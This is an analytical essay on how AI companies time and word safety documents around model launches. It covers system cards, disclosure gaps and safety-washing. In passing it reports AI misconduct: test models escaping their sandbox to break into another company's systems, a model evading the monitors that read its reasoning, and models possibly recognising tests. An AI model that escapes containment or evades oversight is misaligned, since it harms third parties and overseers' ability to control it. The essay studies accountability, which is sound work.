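# AI safety announcements timed around product launches: telling public relations from accountability

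## What AI companies publish about safety, and what would make it accountability

Safety communication is anything a company publishes about the risks of its AI systems or how it manages them. Companies that develop large AI models publish a good deal of it, from long technical reports to a paragraph in a sales announcement. Much of it appears on the day a new model goes on sale. This timing raises doubt about its purpose, because a document can inform the public, commit the company to something, help sell the product, or do several of these at once.

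OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how launch materials and press coverage arrive together. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing that morning with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company had given Franzen's outlet the launch materials in advance. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, described a video demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. The two articles went online within seconds of each other at 11 a.m. Pacific time, which suggests that OpenAI had told reporters not to publish before then.

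OpenAI published three documents that day. The product post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, included test scores, customers' praise and prices, and claimed that Astra was the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that a model acts as its developers and users intend. A separate post, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), made seven numbered points. Four were favourable comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another disclosed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Another disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor and sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the systems that read its written reasoning. The third document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), opens with almost the same seven points and then gives the test results behind them.

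OpenAI's launch-day product post for Astra reported a safety result without a caution that the company later added to the system card. In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The product post reported that Sol had done so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

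The company was selling a product, informing the public, or answering for its decision to release a model with dangerous abilities, depending partly on which document one reads.

### The documents and what they can commit a company to

The company itself writes nearly all of these texts. Outsiders contribute test results, quotations or a review, and the company decides where those appear.

| Document | What it contains | Main readers | What it can commit the company to |
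|---|---|---|---|
| System card (some companies call it a model card) | A model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards, usually at release | Researchers, specialist commentators, reporters, cautious customers | The accuracy of its account; it promises little about later conduct |
| Safety framework | The company's own rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them | Staff, researchers, regulators | Stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance |
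| Compliance framework | A separate text that the company writes to satisfy a law | Regulators | What the law demands, which may be less than the safety framework |
| Risk report | An argued case, often across several models, for how much risk remains | Researchers, outside reviewers | A stated judgement that later evidence can contradict |
| Governance announcement | A change in who decides about safety, or how: a committee, an access rule, a delay | Press, investors, lawmakers, staff | The new arrangement, for as long as the company keeps it |
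| Voluntary pledge | A public promise to a government or the public | Governments, press | The promised act, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise |

These documents depend on one another, and parts of a system card make little sense without the framework behind them. Two days before the Astra launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic assessed the model against its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and against a compliance framework. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The second judgement matters because the safety framework sets a higher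 threshold for that capability, and Anthropic kept the previous model's biological safeguards. On the automation of AI research, the company cited tests by METR, an outside evaluator, as consistent with its own low estimate of the risk.

In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to an August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a different form, presenting its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It then lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Other parts cover redactions, unreleased models, and changes to the thresholds in Anthropic's framework. Because the claims are set out separately, a critic can accept some and dispute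 others.

Few customers will read any of this in full. The readers who do are people like the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) went through the system card for Anthropic's next model section by section two days after its release. He remarked in it that he had "done a lot of these system cards".

### Public relations and accountability

Public relations, in the neutral sense, is communication meant to shape what people think of a company, whether or not it is accurate. It can also be useful. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor probably affected what people thought of OpenAI, perhaps for the better, and it gave researchers a finding to work on.

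The word "accountability" is vague in everyday use. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough for an observer to check whether accountability exists. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition is not limited to public bodies.

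Bovens defined these terms broadly in some respects. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The duty can be legal, informal (as at a press conference) or self-imposed (as in a voluntary audit). Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Scholars disagreed over whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens thought it should, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency isn't enough either, because it may give a forum the information it needs but doesn't ensure that any particular forum examines the conduct. The definition also excludes propaganda and general information for the public.

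OpenAI's safety post supplies the explanation and part of the justification. OpenAI said it thought it could release a model at the Critical level because it had strengthened its protections, and it listed several, including stricter isolation and encryption of the model's files. The post lacks a forum, because OpenAI addressed it to the general public and no one in particular is responsible for examining it. Readers cannot question OpenAI through the post, and OpenAI named no body that would judge whether the protections suffice. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had a duty to explain itself. The company chose the seven points and their wording, but some laws now require certain safety documents, and critics complain when a system card is late or missing, so one could argue that an informal duty has developed.

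By the same test, the press briefing came closer to accountability than the written post. Journalists are a forum in Bovens's sense, and OpenAI's executives had to answer them. Fried reported days of discussion about whether Astra's training had made models harder to monitor. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI would need to strengthen its monitoring and named three ways it might do so. But OpenAI chose the time and held the briefing in private, and reporters who had to publish the same morning had little chance to check safety claims themselves.

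There was no forum with stronger powers. The US government had reviewed Astra before release, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review was voluntary and expressly carried no power of preclearance, meaning official approval as a condition of release. Europe had no pre-release check. Bovens includes a veto in his list of consequences, but on 3 September only OpenAI had one over Astra's release.

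The system card falls between the post and the briefing. It has a public change log, in which OpenAI recorded on 22 September that it had corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because of a misconfiguration. Someone who relied on the first figures can find out that they were wrong. The log lists no cause for the clarifications of 9 September, so a reader cannot tell whether an outsider's question prompted them. Commentators do ask such questions, and they also pass judgement. One of Mowshowitz's headings on the Fable 5.2 card was "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Anthropic has no obligation to reply to it. Bovens had reservations about this sort of accountability to the public and to interest groups, because they often lack the power to judge and impose sanctions.

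There is some evidence that the lack of a forum is common in the industry. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety documents from three major AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving unclear who is accountable. The companies described governance mainly in terms of internal committees and selective calls for regulation. The study used critical discourse analysis, a close and openly sceptical reading of language for the power relations in it. This method can establish how companies write about safety but not how they behave, and engineers at a company with vague documents might still work carefully.

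### Safety-washing

Critics often call it "safety-washing" when a company presents itself or a product as safer, or more concerned with safety, than its conduct supports. The term is based on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. "Ethics washing" was later used for companies that claimed to support principles of AI ethics without acting on them.

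Scholl's post *Safetywashing* proposed the term to people working on AI alignment in July 2022. His main example was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owned, maintained at little cost and featured in television advertisements costing many millions. He expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as better for alignment than they were. The word was older than his post; a commenter recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

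Lizka Vaintrob described safety-washing in more detail in a January 2023 forum post. She wrote that a company might choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, use the word "safety" for other things the public wants, such as unbiased answers, or promote a safety team in the press while giving it little power. She expected this to cause confusion about what matters, create a false sense of security, and lead people to unknowingly work for or fund harmful companies. She also thought that a company that already has a reputation for safety has less reason to do the expensive work.

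The first reply to Vaintrob's post made an objection that still stands. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how a farm treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to show objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The commenter feared that the word would be used to attack anyone with a different view of safety, and gave an example from Vaintrob's own list, noting that many people think making models less biased now is safety work. Vaintrob did not want the word used that way either, but she doubted that the right answers on climate or humane farming were as settled as the objection implied.

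The objection applies more strongly to some accusations than to others. Accusing a company of having inadequate safeguards requires a standard of adequacy, and there is no agreed one, but accusing it of breaking its own published rule requires only the rule and a record of what the company did. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) also avoids much of the difficulty by using the word more narrowly, to mean misrepresenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety. Researchers can look for that by comparing a model's safety scores with its scores on everything else.

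None of these accusations depends on the company's motives, which outsiders can rarely establish and which are normally mixed. Scholl himself guessed that the hotel towel signs did a little good and that some of the people who put them up were sincere. On 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described how 1,000 AI agents had reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under layered safety controls. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), listed the proof among the model's achievements and gave the prices a few lines later. An engineer may learn from Martin's text how to contain a large team of agents, and may also decide to buy the model.

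Readers can learn more by asking what each sentence commits the company to. When OpenAI wrote that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", it described its practice on launch day. Its willingness to use that much compute may be evidence of its intentions, but OpenAI could switch the monitoring off a month later without contradicting the post. When OpenAI called better monitorability "a research priority", it stated an aim that nobody could show it had abandoned. The rule in its safety framework is a stronger commitment. According to OpenAI, the framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only the company's own staff use it, and the company paused internal work that did not comply. An outsider with access to the records could find a breach of such a rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule,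 decides when a model has crossed the threshold for safeguards, and can amend the framework.

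## What the timing of a safety document shows

Outsiders rarely see the records that would show whether an AI company followed its own rules, but they can usually find out when a model became available and when the company published a safety document about it. The gap between those dates determines who can still use the document and gives some evidence of why the company published it.

### Before, on the day, late or never

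A company that publishes a safety document before release can still change its plans in response to objections. A government can object, a customer can postpone a purchase, and reporters have time to consult experts outside the company. Outside researchers gain less, because they can't check claims about the model unless the company gives them access to it. Companies seldom publish this early. Anthropic came close with its August 2026 risk report, which preceded the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Google seems to have done it once by accident. A surviving copy of an early version of its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates from 18 November 2025, a few hours before the launch. According to a note on the copy, Google had posted the file and then withdrawn it.

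Publishing a safety document on release day suits buyers and researchers best. Buyers can read it before they commit, and researchers can compare its claims with the model's behaviour. Reporters have only hours to read it if they want to publish with everyone else. Regulators can still act, but the public already has the model. California now requires large developers to publish a report no later than the release.

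When a safety document comes out well after the launch, some customers have already built products on the model, and anyone who wanted to misuse it has had time to try. The document can still inform later purchases, and regulators can use it to examine what the company did.

If a company never publishes a safety document, outsiders have to learn about the model by using it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Users soon found that the model searched for Elon Musk's opinions before it answered political questions. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer his questions.

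### Release dates and document dates

| Model | Release | Safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First model card, 16 April | 22 |
| | | Card with results on dangerous abilities, 28 April | 34 |
| | | Longer report, late June | About 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | No document |
| Grok 4 | July 2025, by the 17th | Model card dated 20 August | At least 34, by the card's date |
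| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card, 18 November | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | No document |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Model card, 19 February | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card, 3 September | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected testers) | Model card, 13 October | 13 |
| | 13 October 2026 (general release) | The same card | 0 |
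| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | System card, by 11 November | 2 at most |

TIME magazine counted the 22 days for Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the date Google last updated each card, so it shows 27 June 2025 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, ten weeks after the card first appeared. This doesn't affect the conclusion for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, because Google last updated their cards on release day, so the cards can't have first appeared later.

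Grok 4 belonged in the "never" group for some weeks. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. On 29 August TIME reported that xAI had still published nothing, although xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online after that date. In the card, xAI said its work followed its Risk Management Framework. Before releasing the model, the company had published only a draft of that framework, which was largely placeholders. The fuller version came out in August, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

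OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, observed that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and placed its risks below the level that would have prevented release, but that result could not show whether a more capable model's risks were below it too. In the same week, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report. Judging a company's safety reporting by a single release may therefore mislead.

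Google said the Deep Think update was not a new model release. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The version of 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

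A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher inferred that the new Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, which would mean that the public used the model for seven days before Google published its evaluation. The size of the jump and the closeness of the dates support her inference but don't prove it, and it contradicts what Google told her. Google could have avoided the argument by publishing a separate model card for the new Deep Think, as it had done for the previous version six months earlier with the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

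In each of these disputes, the length of the gap depends on what counts as a release or a new model. Gemini 4 Argon is a milder case. Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 13 October, and a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), went online two hours later. The gap is 13 days if counted from the partners' access, but a limited trial is also a reasonable way to find problems before millions of people have the model. The delay would be harder to defend if Google had called the general release a trial.

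A delay also matters more when new models come out quickly. Google published results on dangerous abilities 34 days after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same delay after Argon's general release would have ended on 16 November 2026, two days before Google released another model in the family (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Some buyers would already have been choosing a newer model by the time they could read about Argon's risks.

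### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it advertised the model as leading many benchmarks. A few days later, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* criticised Google for not mentioning safety in the announcement and for not publishing a model card. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish reports, including the results of safety evaluations, on significant new models more powerful than the existing frontier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies report on their models' capabilities and explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing the risks.

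Google offered two explanations in the first fortnight. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that the spokesperson had not said whether British or American government testers had examined the model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release. She said Google made such releases in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a card when the model went into production. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, whom TIME later numbered in the hundreds of millions.

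Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, with a cover and seven numbered pages. Its safety results were mainly five automated scores, each expressed as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content policies in text, for example, had fallen by 3.6%. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too often and could sound "preachy". Google also said it had run tests under its safety framework, but it gave no results from them and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The card mentioned no outside testers.

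Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called the card "meager". He thought its lateness and missing results suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still hadn't finished them. He said it was also possible that Google had finished but had adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a full report once for each family of models. Google's previous report on dangerous-capability tests was also delayed. It came out in June 2024 for a model announced that February, according to Thomas Woodside, cited in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025).

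On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as it stood on 9 May, had a section on critical capability levels, Google's name for capability thresholds. The model had reached none of them, but it had reached an "alert threshold" for help with hacking, an early warning that Google deliberately sets well below the critical level. Google said it was responding by testing more often and speeding up its protections. The first card had said that the model could be preachy but had not mentioned the hacking result.

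The later card also partly explains the timing. Google tests for these capabilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and it sets the alert thresholds low enough that models developed before the next round of tests should not reach the danger level. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level. Under this approach, a company can justify releasing a new model before it has a full set of test results for it. This position is coherent, but outsiders could not judge it in March because Google had not yet published its reasoning for Gemini 2.5.

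Bankston's question about whether the tests were complete remains open. In the April card, Google described its evaluations as "held prior to release" and included the framework tests among them. By May, it had removed those words and moved the framework tests to a separate section. The change may mean little, since the May card covered two versions of the model and Google had repeated only some of the tests on the newer one. Neither card gives the test dates, which would have answered Bankston's question.

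Google also first mentioned "third party external testers" in the 28 April version, but did not name them. The longer June report did not name them either, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they called Google's conduct a "failure to honour" its commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the testers and say when each had access.

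Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, denied the charge. It said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five months after the release, it also told TIME which outside groups had received the model: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the Institute. The Institute had received it only after 25 March. These facts came out because a journalist questioned the company after lawmakers had criticised it, which is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything in the card.

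The wording of the pledges gives Google a better defence than its claim that the release was experimental. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a date for publication, so read literally, they allow a company to report on a model a month after releasing it. The usual reply is that most people would take a promise to report to mean publication in time to be useful, and that a company which meant something else could have said "within two months". Under the literal reading, no delay could break the pledge.

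PauseAI said only that the late report had violated the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment. It accused Google of an explicit violation for not saying, even when reporters asked, whether governments had tested the model. The second accusation is better because it depends less on how one reads the pledge. But the clause on outside involvement also has no deadline, and the one on outside evaluations asks companies to consider them only "as appropriate".

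There is also a practical argument against requiring every report on release day. A fixed deadline may push staff to rush their tests, or to work on what the report needs instead of on the most serious risks. Google's figures give this some support, since they show that results published quickly can need revision. The May card, which used improved evaluations, revised the fall in text violations for the March model from 3.6% to 7.0%, and the fall for image prompts from 4.2% to 0.8%. The argument is weaker for tests meant to inform the release decision, since a company that has run those in time already has results to publish.

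### Evidence from corporate finance

Critics sometimes suspect companies of releasing bad news on dates when few people will notice it. Economists have studied this using listed companies' quarterly earnings announcements. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009), Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet compared how share prices responded to announcements on Fridays and on other weekdays. They expected investors distracted by the weekend to react less at first and catch up later. To make the announcements comparable, they measured how far the earnings in each one differed from analysts' forecasts.

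The immediate response to Friday announcements was 15% lower, and the delayed response was 70% higher. Trading volume was about 8% lower. These results concern investors' attention and do not establish that managers chose Fridays to hide something. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (2016), Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko disputed even the effect on attention, arguing that companies that announce on Fridays differ from the rest and get weaker responses on other days too.

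Much of this does not apply to AI. Finance researchers have many thousands of announcements, a forecast to compare each one with, and a price that moves within minutes. A handful of AI companies publish a few dozen major safety documents a year, and nobody publishes a forecast of what a system card will contain. Investors who react slowly can still trade the following week, but a company can't undo what people have already done with a released model. AI companies also don't seem to favour Fridays. Of the dated documents in the table, only the June 2025 update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out on one.

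A launch also differs from a quiet Friday because it is when the company gets the most attention. *Driven to Distraction* (2009), by David Hirshleifer, Sonya Lim and Siew Hong Teoh, offers a closer parallel. It found that investors respond less to one company's earnings on days when many others announce theirs. On launch day, readers may overlook a warning in a system card because they are also looking at benchmark scores, demonstrations and prices, even though the company has hidden nothing. Other companies' news may distract them too. Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card on the day that OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. If Google wanted the card to go unnoticed, it failed, because Fortune reported on it the next day. The shared date is weak evidence of such intent anyway, because few weeks now pass without an AI model release.

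### How much a punctual card proves

A rough calculation with invented figures helps show how much we can learn about a company from a publication date. Suppose half of all AI companies are "accountable" and would publish safety results even if doing so hurt them, while the other half are "image-minded" and publish when it helps their reputation. Suppose also that 95% of the accountable companies and 80% of the image-minded ones publish a card on release day. The second figure is high because a card takes little work compared with a launch, and a missing one attracts bad publicity.

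Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a company is accountable:

- after a punctual card, 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54
- after no card on the day, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20

Publishing a card on time therefore raises the probability that a company is accountable from 50% to 54%, while failing to do so lowers it to 20%. Lateness is stronger evidence because both kinds of company usually publish on time, but a company concerned with its image is four times as likely to be late as an accountable one.

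A long record of punctual cards strengthens the evidence slowly. If each release counted as independent evidence, eight punctual cards in a row would bring the probability to just under 80%, and one missing card after that would return it to about 50%. Even the 80% figure is too high, because releases are not independent. Once a company has a routine for producing cards, the eighth reveals little that the seventh did not. A legal duty to publish weakens the evidence further, because it gives image-minded companies another reason to be on time.

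The result for a missing card depends heavily on how often accountable companies fail to publish one by launch day. If careful testing often takes longer than the launch schedule allows, they might meet that date in 85% of launches instead of 95%, and a missing card would then lower the probability only to 43%. The calculation also treats a card that comes three weeks late the same as one that never comes, and it leaves out the document's contents. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card of April 2025 was seven pages long and named no outside testers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. That difference is better evidence of a change at Google than the Argon card's on-time release.

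## How safety announcements influence customers, investors and lawmakers

A long safety report can affect people who never read it, because they hear about it in a sales meeting, a news story or a speech. Safety announcements might reassure buyers, make one company look more careful than its rivals, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, or change the rules that lawmakers write. The best evidence is about support for regulation, and it comes from experiments on environmental policy. Claims about the other effects are based mostly on journalists' reports, analysts' opinions and close readings of the companies' own statements.

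### A busy fortnight in June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their critics an example of safety warnings that coincided with plans to sell shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic File for IPOs in the Same Week* (Turner, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June and OpenAI on 8 June. In the week of its filing, Anthropic also published the paper "When AI builds itself" and called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in developing the most powerful models, so that policy could catch up. It released a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to the blog post *Why Anthropic and OpenAI’s S-1 Filings Matter* (2026). On 11 June, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) described these events together and added that both companies had offered developers free tools to win more users.

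This account fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Stan's article describes both companies as calling for a global slowdown, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that they wrote differently about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain. OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028 and, according to Daily Sabah, treated it as a goal. OpenAI's launch may also fall outside the fortnight, since *OpenAI and Anthropic Keep Warning About a Future They’re Building* (2026) identifies OpenAI's new model as GPT-5.5 and spreads the two companies' launches over two months.

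The critics Daily Sabah quoted saw the warnings as "fear-mongering" or a calculated attempt to win over investors. It is unclear from the dates whether they were right, because a company prepares a listing for months and neither company had fixed a date for selling shares. OpenAI said it might still prefer to stay private for some purposes. The dates do show that customers, investors and governments received the warnings and the sales material together, so a statement meant for one audience also reached the others.

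### Reassuring customers

Businesses are probably the customers most willing to pay for safety. A hospital that gives a model access to patient records wants to know that the model won't leak or delete them. Gioino (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had assured corporate buyers by emphasizing safety that the company's models were less risky than competitors'. That is plausible, but she cited no sales figures or survey of buyers, who may simply have liked the product.

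Buyers also have more reason to care about risks to themselves than about risks to other people. OpenAI promises business customers that it doesn't train its models on their data by default, and De and colleagues found this promise among its safety documents. A customer who doubts it can switch to another company. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon mostly endangers people who have no part in the sale. Commercial pressure may therefore do more to protect customers' data than to protect everyone else.

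Some safety measures also bring in customers directly. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme of controlled access to its more powerful Mythos model, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. According to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the wider access is meant to improve cyber defence. That purpose may well be genuine, and the programme also introduced Anthropic to many potential large customers.

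Talk of danger may make the general public more distrustful of AI. Gioino argued that when Amodei associates Anthropic with safety, he implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. She said most people remember only the danger, and cited polls in which nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Anthropic opened a television advertisement with a burning house and then asked whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had thought it was satire.

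She draws a comparison with airlines. According to the historian Richard Popp, airlines by the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am advertised its security during the hijackings and bomb threats of the 1980s. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. One aviation security expert told her that the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" after that.

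Amodei rejects this explanation of the polls and blames the public's low opinion of AI on the industry's failure, so far, to deliver promised benefits such as cures for diseases. None of the figures Gioino gives compares people who had heard the warnings with people who had not, so the polls don't show which of them is right. Airlines could leave safety out of their advertising because regulators inspected the planes anyway, but an AI company that did the same would withhold information that customers have few other ways to get.

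### Looking more careful than the competition

De and colleagues' study of 75 safety documents is the most systematic description of how companies present themselves as careful. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic based on chatbot market share, and used Google to search each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and screened them for relevance, finishing by July 2025. The documents were 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research pages.

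Two of the researchers read samples and agreed on labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". One of them then applied the labels to every document. The team compared the documents by what the companies discussed, how they worded it and what they left out.

They found that the companies claimed authority through expertise. OpenAI argued that advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AI's effects on society, so it had to build the most advanced AI. It named the experts on its safety committee and the former security officials who advised them, including a retired general. Anthropic publicised the appointment of a foreign policy specialist to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body that helps it pursue its public mission. Anthropic also compared AI testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and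 test flights for new aircraft. Outside inspectors can shut down a nuclear plant or ground a plane, so the comparison suggests stricter supervision than AI companies face.

The companies also described safety as work that nobody can finish before a product's release. OpenAI wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory. De and colleagues thought such statements leave room for failure. They do, but OpenAI's statement is also true, and a company that claimed to have foreseen every use of its model would deserve less trust.

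The method limits what the study can show about influence. Google's ranking determined which documents the researchers saw, and they excluded marketing pages, so the collection may lack the launch posts in which safety claims appear next to prices. Another team might also read the same passages more charitably. The most important limit is that the researchers didn't ask any readers about the texts. An investor, for example, might find the comparison with nuclear power reassuring, alarming or trite. The researchers acknowledged that finding out how audiences perceive and act on such language would take surveys or controlled experiments.

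Investors had particular reason to pay attention to safety announcements in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to list their shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. Later that month, the chief executives of both companies warned in essays, posts and speeches that the most advanced models were dangerous. Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that they stood to gain political influence before the American midterm elections and money from the listings. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned that month and called for a pause. Burke wrote that the companies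 treated his resignation as an opportunity to promote their own safety work and present themselves as cautious market leaders.

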